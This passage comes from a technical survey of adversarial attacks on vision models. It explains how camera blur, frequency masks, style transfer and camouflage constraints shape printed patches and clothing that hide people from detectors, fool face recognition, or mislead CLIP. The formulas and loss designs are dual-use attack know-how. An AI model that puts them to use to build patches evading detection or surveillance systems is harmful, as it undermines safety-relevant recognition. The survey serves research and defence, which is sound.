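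Blur softens edges by the same width whatever the size of the shape. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel spreads an edge over about 2.6 pixels, measured from 10% to 90% of the change in brightness. An isolated black square 20 pixels wide stays fully black at its centre, while a square 4 pixels wide keeps 91% of its contrast there and a single pixel keeps 15%. Blur therefore does little to weaken the hard-bordered patches of Bagley and colleagues, provided the flat regions are large enough.

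### Small shifts

Fine patterns also need more exact alignment. Moving a wave of frequency f by s pixels changes its phase by 2πfs radians. A one-pixel shift changes the phase by 18 degrees at 0.05 cycles per pixel, which hardly matters, but by 90 degrees at 0.25 and 180 degrees at 0.5. A 180-degree change puts dark stripes where the light ones should be.

Moving the whole patch weakens the attack only a little if the model responds the same way wherever the patch is. The attack weakens more when parts of the pattern move relative to each other, as on creased cloth, or when the pattern moves relative to the pixel grid. If these shifts are random with a standard deviation of j pixels, they multiply the average of a wave with frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by exp(−2(πjf)²). Opticks' *Dynamic Contributors to the MTF* gives this formula for a vibrating camera. A Gaussian blur with σ = j pixels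 reduces each frequency by the same factor.

### Coarse patterns without a penalty

The same factors affect the optimization if the simulated views include blur and resizing. Let p be the patch and A the blurring and shrinking that turn it into its image in the model's input. The chain rule gives the effect of each patch pixel on the loss L:

$$\nabla_p L(Ap) = A^{\top}\,\nabla_{Ap} L$$

For a symmetric blur, Aᵀ equals A. The gradient is therefore blurred before it reaches the patch, which reduces its fine components by the same factor as the fine detail in the picture.

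EOT averages these gradients over the sampled views. Suppose it samples the three distances in the example equally often, and the model's gradient is equally strong and consistent at every frequency. A pattern with one cycle across the patch then receives on average 96% of the gradient it would have without a camera. A pattern with three cycles receives 73%, and a pattern with 30 cycles receives 13%. In practice the 30-cycle pattern probably receives even less, because small changes in position or scale can reverse the sign of its gradient between views.

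Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, derived this effect for small shifts. They maximized a classifier's loss J averaged over copies of an image x that they had moved by up to 10 pixels in each direction. If T with subscripts i and j denotes a shift by i and j pixels, and w its weight, then

$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,J(T_{ij}(x)) \;\approx\; W * \nabla_x J(x)$$

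The right-hand side is the gradient for the unshifted image, blurred with a kernel W containing the weights. The approximation requires the model's gradient to be nearly the same for shifted and unshifted images. Dong and colleagues tested this indirectly by shifting 1,000 images and checking that the loss of four classifiers varied smoothly. Their perturbations became smoother as they enlarged the kernel, even without a smoothness penalty. They designed these digital perturbations to fool other classifiers and did not print them, but the derivation applies equally to a patch.

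EOT and a total variation (TV) penalty both lead to coarser patterns, but only the TV penalty smooths away detail that the simulated camera cannot record. EOT gives such detail almost no gradient, so it barely changes during optimization. A patch that starts as random noise, as many do, can therefore end up as coarse shapes covered in leftover speckle, which a TV penalty would flatten. The speckle makes little difference to the attack at the sampled distances, but it can interfere at closer range and makes the print look noisier.

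The weight on a total variation (TV) penalty sets a minimum feature size in patch pixels, whereas the minimum under expectation over transformation (EOT) depends on how many input pixels the patch covers in each view. EOT also leaves broad shapes at full contrast and allows fine detail that helps at close range. With EOT, the attacker has no penalty weight to tune but must choose a realistic range of distances.

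If EOT already suppresses fine detail, adding a TV penalty should change little. Bagley and colleagues trained patches using EOT, with and without the penalty, and varied the number of flat regions from 500 to 4,000. In digital tests, the two groups lowered the detector's scores by about the same amount on average. But the flat regions also limit fine detail, so EOT may not be the reason the penalty made little difference.

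### When the simulated camera is too crude

Random transformations do not necessarily favour coarse patterns, however varied they are. A contrast change multiplies all frequencies by the same factor, and added noise does not weaken a pattern's fine detail more than its coarse detail. This is probably why Cheng and colleagues gained nothing when they greatly strengthened the random colour and noise changes in an older method. Random resizing also does little to favour coarse patterns if every sampled view is close enough to resolve the patch's finest detail.

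The resizing function can also make the simulation inaccurate. When nearest-neighbour sampling reduces the 133-square patch to six pixels, each pixel takes its colour from a single square. If the sampling points stay fixed, the optimization adjusts only the sampled squares, and the simulation shows their colours at full contrast. A real camera would average each sampled square with hundreds of others, leaving about a 450th of the contrast. Random shifts spread the gradient over neighbouring squares, which corrects part of the error, but each simulated view still contains detail that a camera would average away.

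Cheng and colleagues point out that the order of operations also matters. Shrinking a patch before blurring it causes aliasing that blurring first can prevent. Their simulation blurs the full-size patch, widening the blur in proportion to the reduction, and then samples it. They fitted its 15 adjustable values to photographs of 45 printed images, taken at seven distances on five days. On other prints, the error from plain shrinking grew from about 0.11 to 0.16 with distance, while their simulation's error stayed near 0.11.

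Camera blur accounts for only part of this improvement. When Cheng and colleagues removed the in-camera colour and sharpening effects, then the blur, then the haze, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. Their large gain in attack success therefore reflects a more accurate simulation overall and does not show how much blur alone contributed.

Simulated tests also need to account for how a camera renders a patch. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks on driving software in the CARLA simulator and adds a step that imitates a camera's lower resolution and anti-aliasing on distant patches. This step softens the harsh edges between patch pixels, bringing the images closer to real camera output.

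### The model must respond to what survives

A coarse pattern can reach the model almost intact and still do nothing. For a small perturbation, the most that a wave of amplitude P(f) can change the model's loss is roughly proportional to

$$H(f)\,G(f)\,P(f)$$

where H is the fraction that the camera passes and G is the model's sensitivity to that frequency. If the camera passes 95% of a coarse wave and 29% of a fine one, but the model is ten times as sensitive to the fine one, the fine wave still has about three times the effect. Only when the camera removes nearly all of it does the coarse wave win regardless.

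The coarse shapes also have to be the right ones, and these can differ with distance. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a random control pattern made of blocks of colour hardly ever hid anyone from YOLOv5. In digital tests, two patches they optimized from different random starts each did better at either short or long range, and averaged 56% and 43%. Using coarse structure mainly for long range and fine detail for short range raised the average to 73%.

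Too much coarseness also weakens an attack. In the tests by Bagley and colleagues, patches with fewer than about 1,000 flat regions were ineffective. Their two main patches had 3,600 and 4,000 regions, or roughly 60 along each side. The camera in the example would resolve regions that small on a 50-centimetre-wide patch only out to about 4 metres.

Lei and colleagues tried to find a balance by multiplying each frequency in the patch by a learned weight. When they used the weights only in the first seven rounds of training, the success rate against small figures (less than 30% of the image height) rose from 83% to 87% in digital tests, while success against large figures barely changed. When they kept the weights throughout training, they report only 78% for small figures, worse than with no weights, and attribute the drop to excessive suppression of frequencies. But the results for that version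 are within 0.01 percentage points of those they report for a JPEG-compressed copy of the better patch, so one set is probably a copying error.

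## Frequency restrictions on classifiers, from 2018 on

Cameras preserve coarse patterns better than fine ones, but models might also be more sensitive to coarse patterns. From 2018, several groups restricted digital perturbations to chosen frequencies and fed the altered images directly to a classifier. Because no camera was involved, any advantage of coarse patterns had to come from the model or from software that filtered the image first.

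At the time, many researchers thought of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise that filtering could remove. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, so a filter can weaken such noise and leave the picture recognizable. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) notes that most of the winning defences in a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, relied on denoising, median filters or random transformations. Several groups had also proposed JPEG compression as a defence. Kurakin and colleagues' blur and JPEG tests seemed to support the view that filtering worked, although they had not designed their perturbations to survive a filter.

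### Keeping a block of low frequencies

Most of these experiments use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses an image as a sum of cosine waves. For one colour channel X of d by d pixels, the transform gives each wave a weight V:

$$V_{a,b} = c_a\,c_b \sum_{p,q} X_{p,q}\,\cos\frac{\pi a(2p+1)}{2d}\,\cos\frac{\pi b(2q+1)}{2d}$$

Here p and q are a pixel's row and column, counted from 0, and the constants c keep the sum of squares the same in X and V. The indices a and b count half-cycles down and across the image, so index a gives a vertical frequency of a/(2d) cycles per pixel. The weight at a = b = 0 represents average brightness. There are as many weights as pixels, and the inverse transform (IDCT) rebuilds the image exactly.

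To restrict a perturbation δ to an n-by-n block of low frequencies, the attacker multiplies its weights by a mask M, which is 1 where both indices are below n and 0 elsewhere:

$$\delta_n = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The mask keeps n² of the d² weights, and the optimization adjusts only those. A blur weakens fine waves gradually and a total variation penalty discourages them, but a mask removes all frequencies outside the block, even those that would help the attack.

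### Fewer queries

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) wanted to reduce the number of queries that black-box attacks need. In each query, the attacker submits an image to the model and sees its answer. Many black-box attacks try random changes to an image and keep the ones that help. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so most random changes achieve little.

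They first added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how often the classifier ResNet-50 changed its answer. At the same overall strength, low-frequency noise changed the answer more often than ordinary noise. The effect was greatest when the noise used only about the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis, or 1/64 of the frequency weights. At that setting, the finest wave along an axis has about 17 pixels per cycle.

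Guo and colleagues next modified the boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original photograph in random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. With low-frequency steps, the median number of queries needed to make the perturbation small enough fell from 4,020 to 1,128. Low frequencies explain only part of this reduction, because the modified attack also used a new step-size rule that halved the number of queries per step.

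A second attack, based on natural evolution strategies (NES), gives a fairer comparison. It estimates the gradient from the model's scores for many noisy copies of an image. Restricting the noise to the lower half of the frequencies along each axis reduced the median number of queries from 22,389 to 12,444.

Guo and colleagues also put two defences in front of the classifier, JPEG compression and rounding each colour to eight levels. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either. The low-frequency version reduced the average squared error to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, although the attacker did not know which defence was in place.

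Brunner and colleagues had a similar idea at about the same time. They drew the random steps of the boundary attack from Perlin noise, a cloudy pattern that graphics programmers use for textures. The attack had to make the classifier Inception v3 give a chosen wrong label within 15,000 queries. Changing only the noise raised the success rate on 1,000 images from 33% to 57%. Adding a mask that concentrated changes where they were most needed, along with gradients from another model, raised it to 85%.

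They suspected that frequency was a key factor in how well perturbations survive filtering. They pointed to the examples that Athalye and colleagues had optimized over many transformations, which seemed to contain very little high-frequency noise.

These results show that coarse perturbations can have an advantage even in attacks that don't involve a camera. But a random search might benefit from any restriction that leaves it fewer directions to try.

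### Low, middle, high and random masks

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the two explanations by comparing masks of equal size. The masks kept the lowest frequencies, a middle band, the highest frequencies or a random selection. For images of 299 by 299 pixels, the low-frequency mask kept 256, 128, 64 or 32 frequencies along each axis, and the other masks kept the same number of weights. Keeping 128 leaves 128²/299², or about 18% of the weights. The frequencies in the table below follow from the paper's formulas for the masks at that size, and the last column shows the effect of the one-pixel Gaussian blur used earlier.

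| Mask | Cycles per pixel, along the axis with the finer detail | Most contrast that the blur would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.21 | 100% |
| Middle | 0.32 to 0.38 | 13% |
| High | 0.45 to 0.50 | 2% |
| Random | scattered | varies |

The middle band is in the middle by number of weights. Its waves are only about three pixels long, which most people would call fine detail. Even the low block includes waves about five pixels long, which are hardly coarse.

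The attacks used gradients and could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the limit in the 2017 competition. The limit was 32 for attacks that had to produce a chosen wrong label. Sharma and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier and one trained on perturbed images with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. They also placed each of the competition's four best defences in front of the second classifier: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a mixture of geometric changes, and a median filter.

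The low-frequency mask outperformed the other three in every setting. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking and then enlarging it, gave the same trends. The benefit therefore came from the low frequencies and not merely from a smaller search space.

Compared with leaving the perturbation unrestricted, the mask made white-box attacks on the undefended classifier less successful and did not help perturbations transfer to it from other undefended models. Against the adversarially trained classifier, the mask helped attacks that had only one step or had to produce a chosen label, but not ten-step attacks that could produce any wrong label.

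The advantage of low-frequency perturbations was largest against the four added defences. The competition's winning denoiser gave the adversarially trained classifier no extra protection from them. They also transferred better from other models to the defended ones, except when the attacker required a particular label. Those attacks rarely worked with or without a mask. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences mainly removed weaknesses at higher frequencies and left defended models roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

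The undefended results seem to contradict the query savings, since ResNet-50 and Inception v3 were also undefended. The difference lies in how the attacker searches. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss and Pg the part of it inside the low-frequency block. For a small perturbation of length ρ, the approximate effects on the loss are:

| Search | All D weights | Block of k weights |
|---|---|---|
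| Follows the gradient | ρ‖g‖ | ρ‖Pg‖ |
| Random, typical effect | ρ‖g‖/√D | ρ‖Pg‖/√k |

Restricting the frequencies can only hurt an attacker who can follow the gradient g, because its projection onto the allowed frequencies, Pg, is never longer than g. The restriction helps a random search if the allowed block of frequencies holds a larger fraction of the gradient's squared length than its fraction of the dimensions.

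In a white-box test by Guo and colleagues, an attack restricted to a low-frequency block with 1/64 of the weights still succeeded on every image, but its mean squared error was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack. If the model is nearly linear over such small changes, the block held roughly 1/2.5, or 40%, of the squared gradient. Random noise inside the block would then have √(0.4 × 64), or about five times, the typical effect of ordinary noise. Random guesses can therefore work best at low frequencies, even though the strongest perturbation also uses fine detail.

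Restricting an attack to very few frequencies can also make it less successful. Guo and colleagues' white-box success rate fell to 56% when they used 1/1,024 of the weights. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, Sharma and colleagues found that restricting frequencies only lowered success. Against an adversarially trained classifier, success fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 46.4% with 16 per axis and 26.5% with four. They attribute this to the narrow range of frequencies in such small images. Four frequencies per axis allow at most 1.5 cycles across the image, compared with 15.5 for their strictest ImageNet mask.

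Low-frequency perturbations were also easier to see. At the competition's limit of 16/255, people could see perturbations restricted to 128 or fewer frequencies per axis, although the pictures remained recognizable. Sharma and colleagues describe the unrestricted ones as imperceptible. The limit, like other Lp norms, does not distinguish speckle from a broad ripple. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025), which attacks models that describe pictures in words, excludes low frequencies because changes to them are easier to see.

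### Sensitivity to single waves

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured sensitivity one frequency at a time. They added a single wave to each test image X:

$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

U is a wave of unit length at frequency (i, j), v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Plotting the error rate for each frequency gives a map of the model's sensitivity. The method does not optimize the perturbation, so the map shows how a model responds to a wave in general. An attacker who does optimize it can do more damage at the same strength.

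Normally trained models were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adding certain single-frequency waves with an L2 norm of 15.7 lowered ImageNet accuracy below 30%, and some with a norm of 24 lowered it below 10%, though people could still recognize the images.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the model much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Training with random noise had a similar effect. When Yin and colleagues added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the normally trained model made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two. The same trade-off appeared with everyday changes to an image. Loss of contrast is a low-frequency change, and adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe loss from 86% to 55%.

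They then computed optimized perturbations and examined their frequencies. On the ordinary model, the perturbations were spread almost evenly over all frequencies. Natural images are mostly low-frequency, so an even spread looks like an excess of fine detail, which probably explains the belief that perturbations are high-frequency noise. On the adversarially trained model, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, with a spectrum like that of natural images.

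This also explains why removing high frequencies is not a general defence. A filter can defeat a perturbation made without it in mind, but an attacker who expects the filter can search among the frequencies it lets through, and the ordinary model has weaknesses at nearly all of them. Yin and colleagues add that a perturbation's spectrum depends on the method that produced it, so a defence cannot rely on one typical spectrum.

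Low-frequency weaknesses may also be harder to remove through training. Yin and colleagues trained a model on noise with the same spectrum as fog. It became less sensitive to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, because natural images contain less information there, but cannot do the same with low frequencies.

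### Faces, transformers and vision-language models

An attacker may do better with both low and middle frequencies than with the lowest alone. In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) designed perturbations to stop face-recognition services from matching photographs that people post online. Websites usually compress these photographs, so the perturbations had to survive JPEG compression. The researchers removed one frequency at a time from the photographs and found that recognition depended most on roughly the first 20 of 112 frequencies along each axis, but that the next 20 also mattered. JPEG mainly weakened those above the 50th.

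They optimized the perturbation on an adversarially trained model, which pushed it towards low frequencies without a mask. To add middle frequencies, they included a second model with weaker adversarial training. On one standard set of faces, the success rate against a different model rose from 77% to 97%, and after strong JPEG compression it rose from 76% to 96%. The middle frequencies may not explain the whole improvement, because perturbations optimized on two models generally transfer better than those optimized on one.

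This also does not contradict the finding that low frequencies work better than middle ones. The first 40 of 112 frequencies reach about 0.18 cycles per pixel, which is within the low block of 128 frequencies that Sharma and colleagues used.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler comparison that kept the models and the attack the same to isolate the effect of filtering. They made perturbations on one undefended ImageNet classifier, with and without removing roughly the highest fifth of the frequencies along each axis, and tested them on another. The unfiltered perturbations worked better without JPEG compression, but the filtered ones worked better after it.

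Most of this early work used convolutional networks, which build their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers instead divide an image into square tiles and compare all the tiles with one another. Findings differ on which frequencies matter most for vision transformers.

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) passed clean and perturbed images through low-pass filters of increasing width. Convolutional networks classified both kinds about equally well when only low frequencies were present, and an accuracy gap appeared once the filter admitted middle and high frequencies. Three types of transformer already showed a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. Adversarially trained convolutional networks also showed a gap at low frequencies, consistent with the earlier spectra.

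In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The versions they tested use a transformer to process images. They searched each frequency band for the perturbation that most changed CLIP's internal description of an image, and middle and high frequencies had a much larger effect than low ones. A low-frequency attack needed a perturbation limit of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with a limit of 2/255, and it left visible waves in the image.

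Chen and colleagues filtered finished perturbations, which shows where in the spectrum an unrestricted attack's strength lay, while Nie and colleagues measured the damage an attack can do within each band. The first study also used datasets of small images, and the second used larger photographs. Band labels are inconsistent too, since *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) divides the spectrum into four bands and places much of what earlier work called high frequency in the middle ones.

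Adversarial training has a more consistent effect. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that it shifts the first layer of CLIP towards low-pass filtering, as the 2019 sensitivity maps would suggest. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, in language models that accept images, noise of equal strength does the most harm at the frequencies the model is most sensitive to. So a coarse pattern that works well on one model may work poorly on another.

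### From bounded perturbations to printed patches

These results suggest that coarse patches work better against an ordinary model mainly because the camera removes fine detail, much as JPEG did in the face-recognition study. Without such a filter, the unrestricted perturbation was stronger. Against an adversarially trained model, coarse patterns may have an advantage even before the camera filters the image.

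The extra strength that low frequencies require is a smaller problem for a patch than for a faint digital perturbation. For CLIP, the strength rises eightfold, from 2/255 to 16/255, but that is still only a sixteenth of the range between black and white. A patch is visible anyway, so it can use the whole range. The extra strength becomes a problem again if the patch must also pass for an ordinary print, since that limits its colours and shapes.

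A pattern that is coarse relative to its patch is also finer relative to the whole image, and these studies measured frequencies over the whole image. In the earlier example, a half-metre patch 20 metres away spans 13 input pixels. One cycle across it is about 0.08 cycles per pixel, which is above the 0.06 at which the random noise of Guo and colleagues worked best. At 4 metres, the same cycle is 0.016 cycles per pixel. A pattern may therefore fall within a classifier's sensitive frequency band at one distance but not at another.

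These sensitivity maps are a risky basis for predicting whether a patch will succeed. They describe the effect of small changes spread over a picture, to which a model may respond almost linearly. A patch replaces part of the scene with strong colours and can introduce shapes that the model treats as separate objects.

A patch that can use any colour may still depend on fine detail. Nie and colleagues placed a digital patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the corner of each image, which reduced CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 0%. A defence that uses a low-pass-filtered copy of the image as its guide restored accuracy to 57.3%. The patch evidently relied on fine detail, as might be expected when nothing in the optimization requires it to survive blur. The same defence restored accuracy to only 3.7% after an attack that changed the colours of the whole image, a change that filtering leaves almost intact.

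All these experiments used classifiers, face-recognition models or vision-language models, and it is still unknown whether current object detectors have similar sensitivities. Detectors must find the same kind of object at many sizes, so the useful frequencies probably change with the size of the target. The frequency weights of Lei and colleagues helped mainly against small figures, which hints at this.

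## Style transfer, reference images and camouflage, from 2020 on

A smooth, coarse patch can still work when photographed but look too odd for anyone to choose to wear. Making the pattern fainter doesn't help much. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) printed perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel. To make a classifier mistake tree bark for a street sign, they had to allow clearly visible changes of up to 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, and even changes that large failed on a jersey.

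From about 2020, researchers allowed large perturbations but restricted their appearance. Some gave the pattern the texture of rust, snow or bark, some kept it close to a chosen picture, and some limited it to the shapes and colours of camouflage cloth.

### How style transfer works

Duan and colleagues used neural style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge had developed to repaint photographs in the style of a given artwork. The method uses a convolutional network already trained to classify images. Each layer has many channels, and each channel measures how strongly one kind of feature, such as a ragged edge, appears at each position in the image. Style transfer adjusts the image's pixels to reduce two losses while keeping the network fixed.

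The content loss compares the altered picture x′ with the original x:

$$L_c=\sum_{l}\big\|F_l(x)-F_l(x')\big\|_2^2$$

where F_l(x) contains the values of all channels at layer l. The comparison goes position by position, so it keeps objects where they were.

The style loss compares Gram matrices. If F with subscripts a and k is the value of channel a at position k, then

$$G_{ab}=\sum_k F_{a,k}\,F_{b,k}, \qquad L_s=\sum_l\big\|G(F_l(x^s))-G(F_l(x'))\big\|_2^2$$

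where xˢ is a picture in the desired style. An entry of G is large when two features tend to be strong in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which features occur together but not where they occur.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for brown areas and one for ragged edges, and the picture has four positions. In a photograph of rust, the brown channel reads 2, 0, 1, 0 and the edge channel reads 1, 0, 2, 0. Each channel multiplied by itself gives 2² + 1² = 5, and the two multiplied together give 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so

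$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares two other pictures with this one.

| Picture | Brown | Ragged edges | Difference by position | Style loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same stains, moved | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0, 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Edges away from the brown areas | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 10 | 32 |

The moved stains match the rust's style perfectly, although they differ more from it when compared position by position. An attacker can therefore use the optimization to put the stains wherever they most mislead the classifier.

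### AdvCam

The method of Duan and colleagues, AdvCam, minimizes

$$L=(L_s+L_c+L_m)+\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here L_m is a total variation (TV) penalty in the square-root form. To obtain a chosen wrong label t in place of the right label y, the adversarial loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\log p_t(x')+\log p_y(x')$$

where p is the probability that the classifier gives each label. The attacker also chooses a region, and after each step the program restores every pixel outside it.

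The content loss matters only when the region contains something recognizable. In side-by-side examples, it preserved the design of a traffic sign but made little difference to a table lamp. The smoothness penalty changed the appearance only slightly, so most of the natural look comes from the style loss. Duan and colleagues still recommend the penalty for printed attacks, citing the eyeglass study by Sharif and colleagues.

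For printed attacks, they replace the adversarial term with

$$\max_{T}\;\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}\big(o+T(x')\big)$$

where o is a random background and T a random rotation, resizing and shift of colour. Expectation over transformation (EOT) would average the loss over such changes, whereas AdvCam optimizes for the worst of them. None of the transformations is a blur, so only the resizing and the TV penalty discourage detail too fine for a camera. A style such as bark needs fine grain to look right up close, and nothing in the loss prevents the attack from depending on that grain.

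In tests on 2,000 photographs from 50 categories, Duan and colleagues varied λ from 1,000 to 10,000 and the region covered on the object from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels. Raising λ, which gives less weight to a natural look, increased the success rate by up to 20%, while enlarging the region increased it by up to 40%. They chose styles at random, so the test does not show which styles are hardest to combine with an attack.

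In another digital test, they raised λ in steps until the classifier gave a chosen wrong label, which it did for 122 of 150 photographs. People judged these images natural about as often as images with faint perturbations. The attacked classifier was trained separately from the one used for the optimization, but both were VGG-19, which made it an easier target than an unfamiliar model.

They also photographed printed patterns from several distances and angles. Their examples include a stained street sign that the classifier labelled a barbershop and a jersey with a Pikachu logo that it labelled an Irish terrier. They report no success rates for the prints, so the examples show that a printed style attack can work but not how reliably.

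### Staying close to a chosen picture

A style loss does not constrain how the pattern is arranged. An attacker who wants a particular picture, such as a dog on a T-shirt, must also preserve its arrangement.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, imposed a hard limit. Their method, UPC, starts from a natural image I and after each step returns every pixel to within a distance ε of its original value:

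$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta^{t-1}+\Delta\delta,\; I-\epsilon,\; I+\epsilon\big)$$

Here δ is the pattern and Δδ is the proposed optimization step. A total variation (TV) penalty reduces noise in the pattern. UPC attacks both stages of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them.

Each person in the rendered scenes wore eight patterns on different parts of their clothing and accessories. One version of the detector recognized standing figures as people in 7% of images, compared with 96% when unaltered natural images covered the same places, so covering someone with pictures does not by itself explain the effect. Seated figures were harder to hide because the pose concealed some of the patterns, and the detector recognized them in 46% of images. When volunteers wore printed patterns and walked towards a camera, the detector recognized them in 23%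 of 3,693 frames. Motion blur made the patterns less effective.

Huang and colleagues do not state ε or compare different values, so their results do not show how much the limit reduces the attack's success. *Legitimate Adversarial Patches* (LAP; Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2021) also started from a picture. Tan and colleagues chose cartoons because people are used to seeing them on clothes.

A softer alternative is to penalize distance from the picture. Two closely related methods do this, DAP, which Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) presented in *DAP*, and AdvART, which Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023) presented in *AdvART*. Both change the patch's pixels directly to minimize

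$$L=\alpha L_{\text{det}}+\beta L_{\text{sim}}+\gamma L_{\text{tv}}$$

L_det is low when the detector has little confidence that a person is present, and L_sim is low when the patch P resembles the chosen picture N. Both methods set α to 1 and γ to 0.5, while β is 4 in DAP and 8 in AdvART. They measure resemblance with the mean squared error (MSE) or the cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{\|P-N\|^2}{n}, \qquad \cos(P,N)=\frac{P\cdot N}{\|P\|\,\|N\|}$$

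where n is the number of pixel values, P · N is the sum of the products of matching pixel values, and ‖P‖ is the square root of P · P.

DAP uses L_sim = −cos². The square slows the similarity term, which otherwise reached its optimum well before the attack did. AdvART's published formula applies the square after the minus sign, which removes the sign and would reward a patch for being unlike the picture. This is presumably a misprint, since the patches resemble their pictures.

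These constraints allow different changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 and changing a quarter of them by 0.2 both give an MSE of 0.01, but only the first stays within UPC's limit if ε is 0.1. An MSE penalty therefore lets the attack concentrate strong changes in a small area. As with any Lp norm, neither constraint distinguishes speckle from a broad stain, so the attack must rely on the TV penalty or EOT to produce the stain.

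Cosine similarity leaves even more open. Doubling every pixel value does not change it, so overall brightness is free. It is also high for almost any pair of ordinary pictures, since pixel values are never negative. If N has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, then for a plain grey patch

$$\cos^2=\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.25^2}=0.8$$

A blank grey square thus earns 80% of the maximum reward, and everything recognizable in the picture accounts for the remaining 20%.

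### Which picture matters

Guesmi and colleagues removed DAP's loss terms one at a time and also changed the picture. They measured mean average precision (mAP) against the boxes the detector drew without the patch, so 100% means the patch had no effect.

| DAP patch | mAP of YOLOv3-tiny | mAP of YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| No similarity term | 2.5% | not reported |
| Dog | 6.5% | 32.6% |
| Bike | 18.4% | 45.5% |
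| Cat | 42.7% | 38.9% |

Without the similarity term, the patch became a conspicuous noisy pattern. When Guesmi and colleagues removed the TV term, the colours changed more sharply. Without the detection term, the patch closely matched the picture but no longer affected the detector. Requiring the patch to look like a dog made it only 4 percentage points less effective on YOLOv3-tiny, but changing the dog to a cat reduced its effectiveness by another 36. Which picture is used can evidently matter much more than whether one is used at all. The best choice may also depend on the detector, because the cat did better than the bike against YOLOv3.

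DAP also simulates creases in cloth. For each crease, it picks a point and a direction, then shifts the patch's pixels along that direction. The shift is largest on the crease line and shrinks with the square of the distance from it. In digital tests, adding creases and other distortions raised the dog patch's mAP on YOLOv3-tiny from 6.5% to 15.4%. But the same two figures also appear as results for two different patch sizes, so it is unclear how much of the difference the distortions caused. On a T-shirt about three metres from the camera, the reported success rate was 65%.

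Guesmi and colleagues compared the two measures of resemblance for AdvART. The cosine version reduced the mAP of YOLOv4-tiny to 8.8%, compared with 14% for the MSE version. It also stayed closer to the artwork, scoring 0.95 against 0.88 on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. This does not show that cosine similarity is better in general, because a given β affects each measure differently. A fair comparison would vary β for both.

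Four other artworks gave an mAP between 9.9% and 15.1%, a much narrower range than DAP's three pictures produced. The artworks may have been more alike, or abstract art may leave more room for changes than an animal with a recognizable outline. The success rate on a printed T-shirt was 72%. In a small survey, AdvART scored far higher for naturalness than UPC, so limiting how much each pixel can change doesn't guarantee a natural look.

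In *Aesthetic Yet Customizable Adversarial Patches Towards Physical Attacks*, Wei, Yu and colleagues treat patch generation as image transformation. Their method takes a picture and produces a version that can fool a detector.

### Camouflage with movable shapes

People expect camouflage to have irregular blotches in a few colours, so an attacker can move the blotches and the cloth will still look natural. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) uses this freedom to design T-shirts and trousers with a method called AdvCaT.

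It is based on a Voronoi diagram, which divides a surface among a set of points by assigning every location to the nearest point. If each point has a colour, the result is a mosaic of flat polygons, and moving the points changes their shapes. A strict diagram gives the optimization no useful gradient, because a tiny movement of a point either leaves a pixel's colour alone or switches it abruptly. Hu and colleagues therefore give each colour i a probability at location x:

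$$w_i(x)=\sum_j \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-b_{ij}\|}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad p_i(x)=\frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)}$$

where b with subscripts i and j is the position of the jth point of colour i. A small α makes the borders sharp. A separate loss keeps points of the same colour apart, which prevents very small polygons.

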